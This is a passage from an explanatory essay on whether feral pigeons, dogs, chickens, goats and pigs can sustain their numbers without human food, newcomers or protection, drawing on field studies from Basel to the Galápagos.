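Cities have more often tried to reduce pigeon numbers by killing the birds. Boxler reports that no city has achieved a permanent reduction by killing alone. The food remains, so the surviving birds raise more young, and others soon move in from other parts of the city. Rose's tracks show how easily birds can move between flocks, since pigeons from all three lofts met at the port.

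In 1988, Basel's university, city government and local animal protection society started a campaign, the *Basler Taubenaktion* ("Basel pigeon action"), to persuade people to stop feeding pigeons. It used pamphlets, posters, newspaper articles and interviews to explain that feeding leads to overcrowded nesting sites and sick birds. The city also ran nine lofts, which staff cleaned regularly. Boxler says the lofts were for education and hygiene rather than population control. Citing Haag-Wackernagel, who supervised her thesis and helped manage the lofts, she considers public education the only effective way to limit feeding.

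Much of the evidence for the Basel approach therefore comes from people involved in it, which makes an independent test in Barcelona valuable. *Reducing the availability of food to control feral pigeons* (2016) reports a one-year study of a public information campaign in two of the city's districts, with a third as a control. People gave the pigeons significantly less food during the campaign. Pigeon density fell by 40% in the campaign districts and did not change in the control district.

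The city also culled some pigeons, which could have caused part of the fall, but a detailed analysis of one district attributed the fall mainly to the reduction in food. Pigeons caught at the end of the year were larger than those caught at the start but in poorer condition. The food shortage seems to have affected birds of different sizes differently, and it left the remaining birds thinner.

### Fewer pigeons, or pigeons elsewhere?

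Some of the Barcelona pigeons may have flown to another district, in which case the campaign moved part of the problem without reducing the number of pigeons in the city.

A 40% fall within a year is probably too fast for fewer births to explain all of it. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the pigeons in a steady population die each year and a campaign halves the number of young. The population would shrink by only 15% in the first year. Even if no young survived, it would shrink by 30%. A 40% fall would therefore require extra deaths or departures, unless Barcelona's pigeons normally die at a very high rate.

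The control district rules out some other explanations, such as a hard winter or a disease that affected the whole city. It also makes it unlikely that many birds moved into that district, but they could have spread over the rest of Barcelona, with too few in any one place for anybody to notice. The poorer condition of the birds that stayed is consistent with deaths from hunger, but hunger would also give birds a good reason to leave.

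Rose's results make it more plausible that birds left. Some animal protection groups oppose feeding restrictions because they believe pigeons cannot fly more than 300 to 500 metres for food and would starve. Rose replies that Basel's pigeons fly several kilometres when necessary. She also argues that a longer search for food leaves less time and energy for breeding, so even the birds that move away would eventually decline in number.

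The colony at St Matthew's gives better evidence of a real decline. After the port closed, it produced about 33 fewer young a year, or roughly 130 fewer over four years, while the colony shrank by 29 birds. The drop in births could easily account for the smaller colony. It may not be the whole explanation, because young pigeons often join other flocks and adults from other flocks join the colony. But this movement does not explain the drop in breeding.

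A pigeon that leaves a city square for another square, a port or a wheat field still eats food that exists because of people. Testing whether pigeons could persist on wild food would require removing all these sources over an area too large for the birds to fly out of. Neither Basel nor Barcelona came close to that. The pandemic lockdowns of 2020 emptied city centres around the world, but they did not remove the food in the fields.

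### Feeding bans

Basel banned pigeon feeding outright in July 2020, but Swissinfo's *Coo d'état* reports that police had issued only eight fines since then. The cantonal government admitted that the ban was hard to enforce and that people still fed pigeons very often, which created a "massive oversupply" of food. It had no recent figures for the number of birds. The last estimate, from 2016, was 5,000 to 8,000, not many more than the grain spilled at the port could once have fed. The ban therefore provides little evidence about whether pigeons need the food, since people kept feeding them and nobody counted the birds.

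Hong Kong banned feeding wild animals citywide in 2024. Cheung's *Hong Kong's pigeon population drops in hotspots across city* describes a morning check by reporters at four places where pigeons usually gathered, which found only a few birds and little bird feed. Despite the headline, the reporters did not count the city's pigeons. Deaths or missed broods could hardly have shrunk the population that quickly, so the birds were probably somewhere else. Only three of the 32 residents the reporters interviewed knew that the ban had taken effect.

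Opponents of Basel's pigeon policy want the birds to be fed in lofts, where their eggs would be replaced with dummies. The canton closed its eight remaining lofts in stages from 2016. A popular initiative with more than 3,000 signatures proposes opening at least one in each neighbourhood, with the aim of halving the population to between 3,000 and 4,000. The cantonal government judged the plan feasible and asked the parliament to accept the initiative as legally valid.

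The plan would cut births directly while keeping food plentiful. Boxler considers egg removal unworkable across a whole city because most nests are hidden or out of reach. Lofts would solve that problem only for the pigeons that nest in them. Pigeons nesting on ledges could keep breeding, perhaps more successfully if they also ate at the lofts, and their young could make up for the births prevented there. Without regular citywide counts, it would be hard to tell whether the number of pigeons had fallen or more of them had moved into the lofts.

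## Newcomers and safety from predators: feral dogs and urban chickens

Basel's pigeons raised fewer young when they lost the grain from the port. Feral dogs can fail to replace themselves even with enough food if too many of their pups die. The population then lasts only as long as dogs from homes and villages keep joining it. Chickens produce young much faster than dogs, but almost any predator can eat an egg or a chick, so chicken numbers depend more on which predators are around.

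### Feral dogs in the Abruzzo

The best-known evidence that feral dogs need newcomers comes from one group in the Apennine Mountains, about 100 kilometres east of Rome. Boitani and colleagues chose the group because it seemed truly feral. Nobody deliberately gave the dogs food or shelter, and they showed no sign of having been socialised to humans and consistently avoided direct contact. Over three years the team recorded which dogs belonged to the group, how they fared, which dogs joined and where they went.

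Boitani and Ciucci (1995), in *Comparative Social Ecology of Feral Dogs and Wolves*, compared these and earlier results on feral dogs with what was known about wolves. They concluded that feral dogs are not reproductively self-sustaining. Many of the young die, and even dogs that run away from people depend on them indirectly for food, space and "co-optable individuals", meaning dogs raised by people that a group can take in from outside. The Abruzzo dogs would therefore have a growth rate (λ) below 1.

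Boitani and Ciucci explain this partly by what they call evolutionary inertia. Dogs have lived with people for so long that natural selection no longer maintains some of the habits that wolves need to raise young. A wolf pack is usually a family whose members help feed the pups. According to *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, feral dogs live in groups of mostly unrelated animals, and females mainly raise their pups alone, though fathers occasionally defend them.

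One group studied for three years is weak evidence for a claim about feral dogs in general. In a group that small, one litter with distemper or the death of one good mother can turn growth into decline, and Boitani and Ciucci describe the dogs' demography as dominated by unpredictable mechanisms. They ask for studies in other conditions and over several generations. The group may also have been a pseudosink, a population whose pups die because newcomers have overcrowded it. To test this, researchers would have to keep village dogs away from a feral group and see whether more of its pups survived.

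### Pups at a dump

*Population and Social Biology of Free-Ranging Dogs, Canis familiaris* (Daniels and Bekoff, 1989) describes a second feral population, observed between June 1983 and December 1984 around a dump outside Navajo, New Mexico, a small community on the Navajo reservation. The population had at least 12 dogs, not including pups. Most belonged to one of two packs that lived near the dump, where food was plentiful.

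The team observed 18 pups from the litters of five females. The researchers found three dead, one probably of distemper, and saw only six after the age of four months, when pups become independent. The others probably died, though some may have wandered off as the pack began to travel more. Bodies were hard to find because eagles, coyotes, ravens and other dogs ate them.

Six young dogs are a lot for a population of 12. If half of them had lived to breed, they could have replaced three adults, a quarter of the population. Daniels and Bekoff leave open whether births maintained the population, which seems right, since they stopped observing the pups well before breeding age.

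The feral population had many possible newcomers. The reservation had few places to take unwanted animals, so people often left them at dumps. The team knew of 54 dogs abandoned during the study, more than four times the number in the feral population, and about 69% were pups. A pack adopted one of these pups, but it is unclear how many others survived long enough to join one.

Observations of the dump dogs also suggest that feral mothers sometimes have help raising pups. Two females in one pack apparently gave birth at about the same time, and the pack reared the ten pups together in a sandstone cave. Two other females left their packs for about two months to raise their litters, and one of them lost all three pups that the observers knew of. *Feral Dogs*, a wildlife-damage guide, describes a pack in Alaska in which only one female gave birth in two years, as is usual in wolves, and says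 that several members of a pack may share the rearing. Feral dogs can probably cooperate to raise pups, but they seem to do so less reliably than wolves.

### How many pups need to survive?

High pup mortality does not prove that dog populations cannot sustain themselves, although it is often taken as proof. Many wild mammals lose most of their young, and whether a population survives such losses depends on how long the adults live and how often they breed.

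It is simplest to count only females. If *s* is the share of adult females that survive the year, and *d* is the number of daughters per adult female that grow up each year, then

λ = s + d

A population in which two-thirds of the adult females survive each year needs one surviving daughter a year for every three females.

The largest set of pup records comes from the streets of West Bengal, India. For *High early life mortality in free-ranging dogs is largely influenced by humans* (2016), Paul, Sen Majumder and colleagues walked every road and lane in seven study areas at least twice a day, looking for litters. Between 2010 and 2015 they followed 364 pups from 95 litters, recognising them by their coats. Half of the pups had gone by 82 days, and only 69 (19%) were still there at seven months, around the age when dogs can start to breed.

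About 0.73 pups per litter survived, and roughly three-fifths of the survivors were female, which gives 0.44 daughters per litter. If, for illustration, two-thirds of adult females survive each year and every female has a litter, λ is about 0.67 + 0.44, or 1.11, and the population grows despite losing four-fifths of its pups. If only half of the females breed in a given year, λ falls to about 0.89, and the population needs newcomers to avoid shrinking. Paul and colleagues did not measure how long the adults lived or what share of them bred, so either outcome is possible.

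### Deaths that people cause

Paul and colleagues attribute 63% of the losses to people, 32% to natural causes such as disease, and 5% to unknown causes. In the first month, when pups stay in the den, nearly all the deaths with a known cause were natural. After that, as the pups began to play in the open, cars hit them, people poisoned or beat them, and children carried them off.

The 63% includes pups that people took away as well as those they killed. The researchers counted pups that were taken as dead unless they came back. They had the impression that some of these pups became pets but most were abandoned and starved. They also counted malnutrition as a human-influenced cause, although it is hard to separate from natural causes. From the fifth month, most recorded losses were young dogs that had gone missing, and some of these had probably moved to another street. The true survival rate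 was therefore probably somewhat higher than 19%.

Still, people clearly reduced the number of pups that grew up. If every pup lost to people had survived, about 70% would have reached seven months, though the real figure would be lower because some would have died of something else. The people whose waste feeds the mothers therefore also remove many of the young, and an estimate of λ on these streets combines the two effects. If the people left, both the scraps and the cars would disappear, and the pup records alone can't show which change would matter more.

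Living farther from people did not protect the pups either. Half of the suburban pups were gone by 71 days, compared with 95 days in the city. Paul and colleagues suggest that cities offer more shelter and food, and that city people interfere less with dogs.

### Streets with few young dogs

If newcomers sustain a population, observers should see many adults and few pups. Smith, Goold and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *Population dynamics of free-roaming dogs in two European regions*, which covered Pescara province, Italy (in the same region as the Abruzzo study), and Lviv, Ukraine. They surveyed four areas in each place five times between April 2018 and July 2019. On three mornings in each round, two people walked a fixed route and photographed every unleashed, unaccompanied dog. They identified 53 individual dogs in Pescara and 182 in Lviv.

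They then estimated how many dogs stayed from one survey to the next, allowing for dogs that were present but out of sight. In both places, a dog had about a 93% chance of still being there a month later, which works out to about 42% over a year. New dogs equal to 5% to 6% of the population arrived each month, nearly making up for the losses.

Adults made up 98% of the dogs that Smith and colleagues saw in Pescara and 95% of those they saw in Lviv. The team saw few nursing mothers and no visibly pregnant females. They conclude that most of the new dogs were probably adults that owners had abandoned or that had moved in from elsewhere.

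A rough calculation supports them. Studies in Africa and Asia report that free-roaming dogs live about three years, which means about 3% die each month. If births alone replaced those deaths, three young dogs for every hundred adults would have to grow up each month. If dogs look young for their first six months, there would be at least 18 young dogs for every hundred adults at an average time of year, or about 15% of all dogs. Young dogs made up 2% of the dogs in Pescara and 5% in Lviv.

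Surveys in other countries have found shares closer to 15%. In *Demographic characteristics of free-roaming dogs (FRD) in rural and urban India*, pups and young dogs made up 17% of the dogs at a rural site and 18% at an urban one. In Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, where Daniels and Bekoff also counted dogs, the share was 14% to 18%. The Indian survey describes its figures as low and suggests early death as the reason. If adults live long enough, early deaths could explain these figures without any shortage of births or need for newcomers. The much lower European figures are harder to explain that way.

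Pups may have been hidden in dens, in bushes or under cars during the morning walks. Both places also had programmes to catch, neuter and release dogs. Neutering reduces births, so a low λ would not by itself show that the dogs could not raise pups. In Lviv, though, the area with the highest share of young dogs (5 of 35) had a neutering programme, while the two areas without one had only 3% to 4%. These numbers are too small to show much.

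The estimates are also imprecise. The plausible range for monthly survival in Pescara ran from 0.81 to 1.00, so between 8% and all of the dogs might remain after a year. A dog counted as lost may only have moved to the next district. Smith and colleagues think that movement explains much of the 7% monthly loss, since deaths at 3% a month would account for less than half of it. Males were much more likely than females to disappear from the Lviv study areas, probably because they roam farther to find mates. A small area can gain and lose dogs all the time while the city as a whole replaces its dogs through births. Photographs can't show whether a new dog came from a home or from another street.

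### Taking births away

Sterilising dogs is a more direct test, because it reduces births but not arrivals. In *Abundance, survival, recruitment and effectiveness of sterilization of free-roaming dogs*, Belo, Struchiner and colleagues (2017) compared two similar areas of Divinópolis, a city in south-eastern Brazil. Every two months for 14 months, they drove along all the streets and caught, tagged and released the dogs they found. In one area they also sterilised 138 dogs, 88% of those they had identified there.

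The number of dogs rose in both areas, and sterilisation made no detectable difference to numbers, survival or arrivals. Belo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to abandonment. They also found that more males than females entered the population, which fits this explanation because dogs bear the two sexes in about equal numbers. But males also wander more, so some of the new dogs may have come from neighbouring streets where nobody had sterilised the dogs.

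Fourteen months is short for a sterilisation trial, and the team could only sterilise dogs as it caught them. City staff also killed 24 dogs infected with leishmaniasis, a disease that affects both dogs and people. Even so, if most of the new dogs had been born locally, sterilising nearly nine in ten of the known dogs should have had a visible effect. The result is good evidence that these dogs' numbers did not depend on their own litters. Most were neighbourhood dogs that several residents looked after, so the trial is weaker evidence about packs in the hills.

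### Where the newcomers come from

When other dogs greatly outnumber feral ones, only a small share of them need to become feral each year to keep up the feral population. A national census in 1981 put the number of free-roaming dogs in Italy at about 800,000, and Boitani and colleagues say that about a tenth of these were feral. That leaves some 720,000 strays and roaming pets. If one in a hundred of them became feral each year, a loss hardly anyone in a village would notice, the 7,200 newcomers would cover a yearly deficit of 9% in the feral population.

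The homes that supply these dogs may not raise enough pups to replace their own animals either. *Domestic Dogs in Rural Communities around Protected Areas* reports interviews with 146 rural households that owned 218 dogs. In one year, 39 pups were born and 14 of them joined the population, while 53 adults died. Births made up for only about a quarter of the deaths, and households brought in another 27 young dogs from elsewhere.

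These households could have bred more dogs, but they got them from other places, mostly by choice. They kept more than seven males for every female, and over a quarter of the females had been neutered. Some owners considered females in heat a nuisance because they attract males that fight. A feral pack near such a community could depend on dogs born far away, and it might lose its newcomers if people in a distant town began to neuter their pets.

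### Dingoes and the dogs of the Galápagos

Some dog populations have survived without people, so the Abruzzo result does not apply to all dogs. Dingoes descend from dogs that seafarers brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, though researchers disagree about how domesticated those dogs were. Dingoes spread across the mainland and raise their own young, including in deserts where hardly anybody lives. Feral dogs also lived for generations on Isabela, the largest of the Galápagos Islands, until a poisoning campaign removed them in the 1980s.

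Three things distinguish these places from the Apennines: prey, competitors and time.

Dingoes eat kangaroos, wallabies and smaller animals, and have also eaten rabbits since Europeans introduced them. On Isabela, dogs could catch marine iguanas, which gather on the shore in large numbers and had evolved without large mammals hunting them. An inexperienced dog could probably live on iguanas much more easily than on the deer and wild boar of an Italian mountain.

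In the Apennines, feral dogs compete with wolves, which hunt large prey better and sometimes kill dogs. The Galápagos had no large native land predators. Australia had the thylacine, a striped marsupial about the size of a dog, but it disappeared from the mainland around 3,000 years ago, roughly when dingoes were spreading.

Dingoes have had over a thousand generations in which natural selection favored good mothers. If evolutionary inertia explains why feral dogs fail, this is long enough for selection to have undone much of that inertia. The Galápagos dogs had perhaps 150 years, and *Feral Dogs* notes that they still resembled the hounds, pointers and borzois that people had brought to the islands.

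The Galápagos case suggests that time matters less than the other two. Dogs that still looked like hunting breeds persisted on an island with easy prey and no wolves. This case is weaker evidence than that of the dingo, because Isabela also had settlements from which a few dogs could have joined the feral packs. The Alaskan pack is another partial exception. *Feral Dogs* reports that pups born there in autumn and winter can survive despite the harsh winters, but two litters in two years do not show that a population can last.

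Boitani and Ciucci's conclusion is therefore probably right about dogs in much of Europe, where wolves or people occupy most of the good habitat and livestock and rubbish are the easiest food. It is much weaker evidence of what dogs can do on an island where they can hunt iguanas.

### Which predators are missing?

Newcomers matter much less to feral chickens because the birds reproduce quickly. A feral hen lays about 24 to 60 eggs a year, far fewer than the 300 or more of a farm hen but more than the 8 to 18 of the wild red junglefowl. If half the hens in a flock die each year, each hen needs to raise one chick a year on average to replace them, since about half of chicks are female. Only 2% to 4% of eggs need to produce a surviving adult. Street dogs in West Bengal, which have about four pups in a litter, could not come close to maintaining their numbers at that survival rate.

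Predators can reduce survival further. Adult chickens roost in bushes and trees at night, where many predators cannot reach them, but a hen has to sit on her eggs on the ground for about three weeks, and her chicks cannot fly at first. A predator that searches the ground by day can eat the eggs, the chicks and sometimes the hen.

In Hawaii, sugar planters introduced the small Indian mongoose in 1883 to kill rats in the cane fields, and it spread on the islands of Hawaii, Maui, Molokai and Oahu. It never became established on Kauai, although people have caught single animals there, and chickens live in large numbers in that island's forests as well as its towns. Biologists usually blame the mongoose for the loss of the wild junglefowl that Polynesian settlers had brought to the other large islands.

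Mongooses do not exclude chickens altogether, since Maui has both mongooses and feral flocks. Around hotels, car parks and gardens, there may be enough food for hens to replace the young that mongooses eat, and traffic and dogs may keep some mongooses away. Nobody has tested the mongoose's effect by removing it from one island or adding it to another, and Kauai differs from its neighbours in other ways. Hurricanes in 1982 and 1992 broke open many coops there, and islanders commonly date the growth of the flocks from those storms.

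Kauai's lack of mongooses is not a human subsidy to its chickens, although port inspectors do try to keep mongooses out. Hawaii had no ground-living mammals before people came, and a mongoose could reach Kauai only with human help. If everyone left the island, the inspections would end, but so would the shipping, and the forest birds would be as safe from mongooses as before. By contrast, leopards stay away from a busy street only while it is busy, so the safety of animals living there is a subsidy from people.

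Bermuda is similar, since it had no native land mammals to eat eggs. People brought the chickens, but they also brought cats and rats, which take chicks, so on balance people have made the island more dangerous for hens. The government traps and kills feral chickens as pests. It has to keep doing this year after year because the survivors breed fast enough to soon replace the losses.

### Town flocks and forest birds

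The chickens of Key West and Miami, in Florida, descend largely from backyard hens and fighting cocks. Cuban families brought many of the fighting birds to Key West in the nineteenth century, and some owners released theirs after Florida outlawed cockfighting in 1986. The birds eat insects, seeds, fallen fruit, scraps and food thrown by residents and tourists.

Local policies both protect urban chickens and try to limit their numbers. Key West treats the chickens as part of the town's character and forbids people to hurt them, but it banned feeding them in 2021, and residents may trap birds on their land and hand them to a wildlife centre. Miami has sent out crews to catch them, though some residents regard the roosters as a symbol of the city. Protection from being caught and eaten by people is also a form of human support. Without such rules, or the tolerance behind them, a town would probably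 have far fewer loose chickens.

Town flocks can therefore have food, tolerance and few wild predators together, which makes it hard to tell which of the three they need. In Oviedo, also in Florida, a well-known downtown flock seems to have dwindled, and local reporters were still asking why in 2025. Disease, construction or one determined trapper can eliminate a flock of a few dozen birds.

The forest birds of Kauai come much closer to independence. They find their own seeds, fruit and insects, roost in trees and raise chicks far from human food waste. Junglefowl had lived on the island for centuries before European chickens arrived. It is less certain that the forest birds manage without newcomers. Kauai's feral chickens are genetically more varied than domestic ones. On average, a feral bird inherited two different versions at 36% of the places tested in its DNA, compared with 29% in domestic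 chickens. This fits the mixed ancestry that Gering and colleagues describe, but it can't show whether the mixing stopped generations ago or continues as town roosters move into the forest.

Even if town birds do join them, the forest birds probably don't need the help, because each hen has to raise only a few chicks to sustain the population. They already live with cats and rats, which would stay on the island if people left. If a pregnant mongoose arrived in a shipping container, it would probably endanger them more than everyone leaving Kauai would.

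## Feral goats and pigs, on islands without people and on the mainland

Kauai's forest chickens probably don't depend on people, but they share an island with towns, and town birds may still join them. Goats and pigs allow a clearer test of whether feral populations can live independently of people. Sailors used to leave both on remote islands as meat for later crews and castaways, and on some of these islands the animals have bred for generations with almost no people present. On the mainland, both species live among water tanks, crops, fences and hunters, which makes it much harder to tell what sustains their populations.

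### Why goats and pigs can live alone

Feral goats can eat most plants, whereas feral dogs have to find meat. In *Introduced land mammals and their impacts on the birds*, Russell and Horn (2021) report that biologists found 50 species of plant in the stomachs of 49 goats from the main island of the Auckland Islands, a subantarctic group south of New Zealand. More than half of the dried weight came from one species of tree, one species of tussock grass and bull kelp, a seaweed. Pigs on the same island eat an even wider range of food. They dig up roots and earthworms, search the shore for kelp and maggots, scavenge dead fish and whales, and take chicks from seabird nests.

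Water limits where both species can live. In cool or damp places goats get much of their water from leaves, and on some dry islands people have seen them drink seawater. In hot, dry weather they need to drink at least every few days. Pigs barely sweat and cool themselves by wallowing, so in the heat they need water daily. The need for water restricts both species far more in inland Australia than on a wet island in the Southern Ocean.

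Both species breed early and often. A female goat can give birth at about a year old, carries her young for five months and often has twins. A kid lies hidden for its first few days and then follows its mother, even over cliffs. Newborn piglets cannot keep themselves warm, so the sow builds a nest of torn vegetation and stays close to it. The Department of Conservation's *Technical feasibility study report* (2021), a New Zealand government plan for clearing Auckland Island of pests, notes that a sow's range can shrink by up to 94% when she gives birth. Mothers of both species can raise their young without help from a mate or a pack.

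The formula from the street-dog example, λ = s + d (yearly survival of adult females plus daughters raised per female), also shows how fast goats and pigs can increase. If nine in ten female goats survive each year, each has twins, one of them female on average, and 60% of the kids grow up, then λ is 0.9 + 0.6, or 1.5. Biologists' estimates for feral goats on good, uncrowded land are close to this figure. At that rate, the population doubles in log 2 / log 1.5 years, which is about 1.7 years, or 20 months.

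Sows die younger than female goats but have more offspring. If six in ten sows survive the year and each has one litter of six, the population holds steady when only 13% of the piglets grow up. If piglets died at the same rate as West Bengal's street pups, this population would still grow by 17% a year.

Real pig populations grow at rates of this order. Researchers in Texas estimated around 2012 that the state's pigs were increasing by roughly 20% a year, enough to double in just under four years, even though hunters and trappers were killing about 29% of them annually. If all of the killed pigs would otherwise have survived, λ without the killing would have been 1.2/0.71, or about 1.7. Some would have died anyway, so the true figure was probably lower.

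### Pigs on Auckland Island

Auckland Island lies 465 kilometres south of the New Zealand mainland, covers 459 square kilometres and has no permanent inhabitants. Captain Abraham Bristow landed pigs at its northern end in 1807, presumably as food for ships and castaways, and others released more at a nearby islet in 1840. Pigs were numerous in the north by 1865 and lived throughout the island by 1886, as they still do.

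People have also tried to live there, without much success. A British colony lasted from 1849 to 1852, settlers from the Chatham Islands left in 1856, and the last farmer had gone by 1910. Coastwatchers, who looked out for enemy ships, stayed from 1941 to 1945. Since then the visitors have been mainly scientists, conservation staff and tourists, who averaged 824 a year in the decade before the feasibility study and can land only with a permit. There are no farms, crops or rubbish tips. The nearest other pigs are several hundred kilometres away, so pigs from elsewhere cannot have kept the population going.

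The study estimates that there are 917 pigs, based on the density on one peninsula where trials took place in the summer of 2018–19, with the caveat that pigs are probably more common in the north. Earlier estimates are roughly similar. In reply to an information request, Maher, a Department of Conservation director, listed one of 860 to 1,080 from the early 1990s and one of no more than 1,500 to 2,000 from 1996. Nobody has counted the pigs across the whole island, so these figures can't show whether numbers are rising or falling.

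The island has about 900 pigs, or two per square kilometre, which is sparse. Young animals make up a smaller share of the population than on the New Zealand mainland, possibly because the climate and poor food kill more of them. The population also fluctuates. Russell and Horn report that it crashed within five years of 1865, soon after visitors had found pigs in every habitat at the northern end.

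The pigs have also used up much of their best food. They have rooted up the megaherbs, large-leaved flowering plants that once grew in meadows, and wrecked the seabird colonies they could reach. The Department of Conservation blames pigs, cats and mice together for the loss of 32 bird species from the island. The pigs survived the loss of easy prey because they could also live on roots, worms and whatever the sea washed up.

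It is hard to find any human subsidy that still helps the pigs. Settlers burned and cleared some forest around the northern harbour and brought in a few weeds, but this affected only a small part of the island. Sealers wiped out the local fur seals within about 20 years, which probably left the pigs with less carrion. The pigs have lasted for more than two centuries, most of that time without people or new pigs arriving, so they fit the independent case in the growth model.

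Eradicating such a population takes great effort because hunters must kill pigs faster than sows replace them, even when only a few are left. According to the Department of Conservation's project prospectus, *Preventing Extinctions & Saving Ecosystems*, temporary fences would divide the island into three blocks. In each block, staff would first trap family groups in pens baited with corn. Helicopter crews with thermal cameras would then shoot pigs on the open high ground, and 18 hunters with 36 dogs would search on foot for survivors. Finally, staff would release pigs wearing satellite collars, and these pigs should seek out any others that remain.

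Removing pigs, mice and cats from Auckland Island (Maukahuka) would take eight years and cost 78 million New Zealand dollars, which the Department of Conservation has not yet raised. Meanwhile, its rangers were servicing trail cameras and mouse traps on the island, according to the department's progress report *The scales of Maukahuka* (2026), which also includes an appeal for donations.

### Releases that failed

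An inventory of islands with feral goats or pigs makes both species look almost impossible to get rid of, because it leaves out the islands where they died before anybody came back to look. The Auckland Islands had enough visitors to record many of the failures. Russell and Horn's history includes these releases:

| Island | Size (hectares) | Animals | Released | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auckland | 45,889 | Pigs | 1807 | Still there |
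| Auckland | 45,889 | Goats | 1840 | Died out by 1844 |
| Auckland | 45,889 | Goats | 1865 | Died out by 1869 |
| Auckland | 45,889 | Goats | 1888 | Lasted until hunters shot the last in 1991 |
| Adams | 9,693 | Goats | 1885 | Died out the same year |
| Enderby | 695 | Pigs | 1867 | Died out by about 1887 |
| Enderby | 695 | Goats | 1865 | Died out by 1889 |
| Ewing | 58 | Goats | 1895 | Died out by 1907 |
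| Ocean | 12 | Goats | 1865 | Lasted until people shot the last in 1944 |

Two releases of goats on Auckland Island failed before a third lasted a century. The climate and plants were much the same each time, so chance probably had a large effect on the outcomes. Many of the short-lived releases consisted of only two or three animals. If people release one male and two females, each with an 80% chance of surviving its first year, there is a 23% chance that the male or both females will die in that year. For the population to last, their kids must also survive.

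Russell and Horn also attribute the failures on Adams Island to small releases and the harsh weather at the exposed southern end of the group. Sheep did no better than goats there, and on Auckland Island people released sheep in five periods without founding a lasting flock.

A herd of pigs on Enderby Island seems to have starved after about 20 years there. The pigs came from Auckland Island, so they were already used to the climate. A visitor found them in poor condition in 1886, and they were gone by about 1887. An earlier herd on Enderby had also collapsed. An observer saw more than 100 pigs at once below the cliffs in about 1850, but none remained by 1856, although settlers may have killed some of them.

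The size of the island probably explains why pigs survived a crash on Auckland Island but not on Enderby. At the density found in the feasibility study, Enderby would hold about 14 pigs. A herd of 100 would eat far more than the island could regrow, and when the food ran out, the pigs had nowhere else to look. On Auckland Island, which is 66 times larger, a few pigs could still find enough to eat in a valley or along the coast.

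Ocean Island doesn't fit this explanation. It covers only 12 hectares, yet goats lived there for almost 80 years, until people shot them to make room for sheep. Either a very small herd survived that long by luck, or somebody added goats without recording it. On Ewing Island, which is almost five times larger, people released two or three goats in 1895. There were a good many in 1904, but they had died out by 1907.

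Russell and Horn cite other research on New Zealand islands which found that populations were generally sure to persist only after more than 25 years. The later herds on Enderby, which lasted 20 and 24 years, fit this rule. The rule probably depends on place as much as time, since populations that survive for 25 years are mostly in places that can feed them.

Dogs also ran wild on Auckland Island. Settlers' dogs escaped in the 1840s and 1850s, and visitors reported others, probably lost or abandoned by sealers, until 1887. None lasted, even though the island had seabirds and sea lions for food and had no wolves. This supports Boitani and Ciucci's view that feral dogs struggle to replace themselves, although there may have been too few dogs to found a population. Cats arrived by 1840 and are still there, with an estimated population of 550 to 690 according to the feasibility study.

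The goats that persisted on Auckland Island never became very numerous. In the 1970s about 100 lived on 40 square kilometres of hills in the north. In 1986 and 1987 people shipped 67 goats to farms on the mainland, and in November 1989 two hunters shot 105. If there were still about 100 goats before the shipments, about 33 remained afterwards and more than tripled in two to three years, a λ of roughly 1.5. There may well have been more goats than anybody had counted, in which case the population grew more slowly.

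### Goats on dry islands

People have taken goats to at least 397 islands (Campbell, Donlan and colleagues, 2004, *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador*). Pinta, in the northern Galápagos, covers 59 square kilometres, has no native land mammals and receives few visitors. Goats probably arrived in 1959, and by 1971 there were at least 20,000.

Those figures imply very fast growth. In one common account, fishermen landed one male and two females. For three goats to become 20,000 in 12 years, λ would have to average (20,000/3)^(1/12), or about 2.1. This is higher than biologists usually report for the species, although a goat can bear young twice in a good year. At a λ of 1.5, the herd would have needed about 150 founders, or three goats would have needed 22 years. Some part of the account is therefore probably wrong, but the goats did multiply without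 anyone feeding them.

Hunters reported killing 41,390 goats on Pinta between 1971 and 1979, more than half of them in 1972. Campbell and colleagues warn that the hunters may have inflated the count, since they were not asked to bring back tails as proof. The survivors are better evidence of independence than the total, because they replaced their losses for two decades without help from people and despite attempts to exterminate them. Managers wrongly declared the island free of goats in 1985 and again in 1990. Hunters killed 23 goats in 1995 and another 65 in 1999, when a better-trained team removed the last of them.

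Pinta's second campaign relied on "Judas goats", which staff fit with radio collars and release to lead hunters to other goats. The method also worked on Isabela, the largest island of the Galápagos. A town lies at Isabela's southern tip, and more than 10 kilometres of bare lava separate the south from the uninhabited north. Goats seem to have crossed the lava only in the later twentieth century.

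*Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands* (Carrion, Donlan and colleagues, 2011) describes how hunters cleared goats from the north of the island. They shot 55,657 goats from helicopters in little more than a year, mainly in the north, then released over 700 Judas goats across the island to find the rest. Some were "Mata Hari" goats, sterilised females on hormones that kept them in heat. The last feral goat in the north died in December 2005. The whole campaign removed 62,818 goats and cost about 4.1 million dollars, and a small number of goats survived in the inhabited south. A few goats might have crossed from south to north each year, but the northern herds were far too large to depend on them.

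On Santiago, where nobody lives, hunters removed 79,579 goats in four and a half years. Killing the last 1,000 took a year and a half and cost $2 million. If a goat population grows by half each year (λ = 1.5), hunters have to kill a third of the goats annually to keep numbers level. Scattered survivors feeding on recovering vegetation probably multiply at about that rate.

People still affect where goats live in the Galápagos by reintroducing them. Carrion and colleagues count at least 12 deliberate releases since 1990. Fishermen left goats as a source of food, and some did so to protest fishing rules. One release put six goats on Santiago three years after the authorities had declared it clear. Such releases can start a herd, but the herds on these islands grew fast enough that they didn't need further releases.

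Guadalupe, a dry volcanic island of about 250 square kilometres off the Pacific coast of Mexico, has the longest history of these three cases. Sailors left goats there in the early 1800s. By the late 1800s there were more than 100,000, according to the San Diego Natural History Museum, and for several decades people rounded them up and exported their hides, meat and tallow. The goat population survived this harvest and ate so much of the vegetation that many native plants disappeared.

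Mexican conservationists removed the goats from Guadalupe between 2002 and 2006, according to a conference abstract by Luna, who worked with the group responsible. From 2007 they used Judas goats to check that none remained. Bowdoin College's *To Catch a Goat* (2016) quotes a figure of about 10,000 goats, while All About Birds' *Mexico's Conservation Efforts Spur Dramatic Recoveries for 20+ Species of Seabirds* gives more than 50,000. The larger number may include goats that people removed earlier. Guadalupe is a less clear example of an independent feral population than Auckland Island or Pinta because it has a small fishing community and a navy base. But the people there mostly killed or sold the goats, and the herd was spread over 250 square kilometres, too widely to live on a fishing village's scraps.

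None of these islands had large predators before people came, so they provide limited evidence of how well feral animals survive where such predators live. Goats that thrive on Pinta, for example, might not last long among dingoes.

### Water and dingoes in the Australian rangelands

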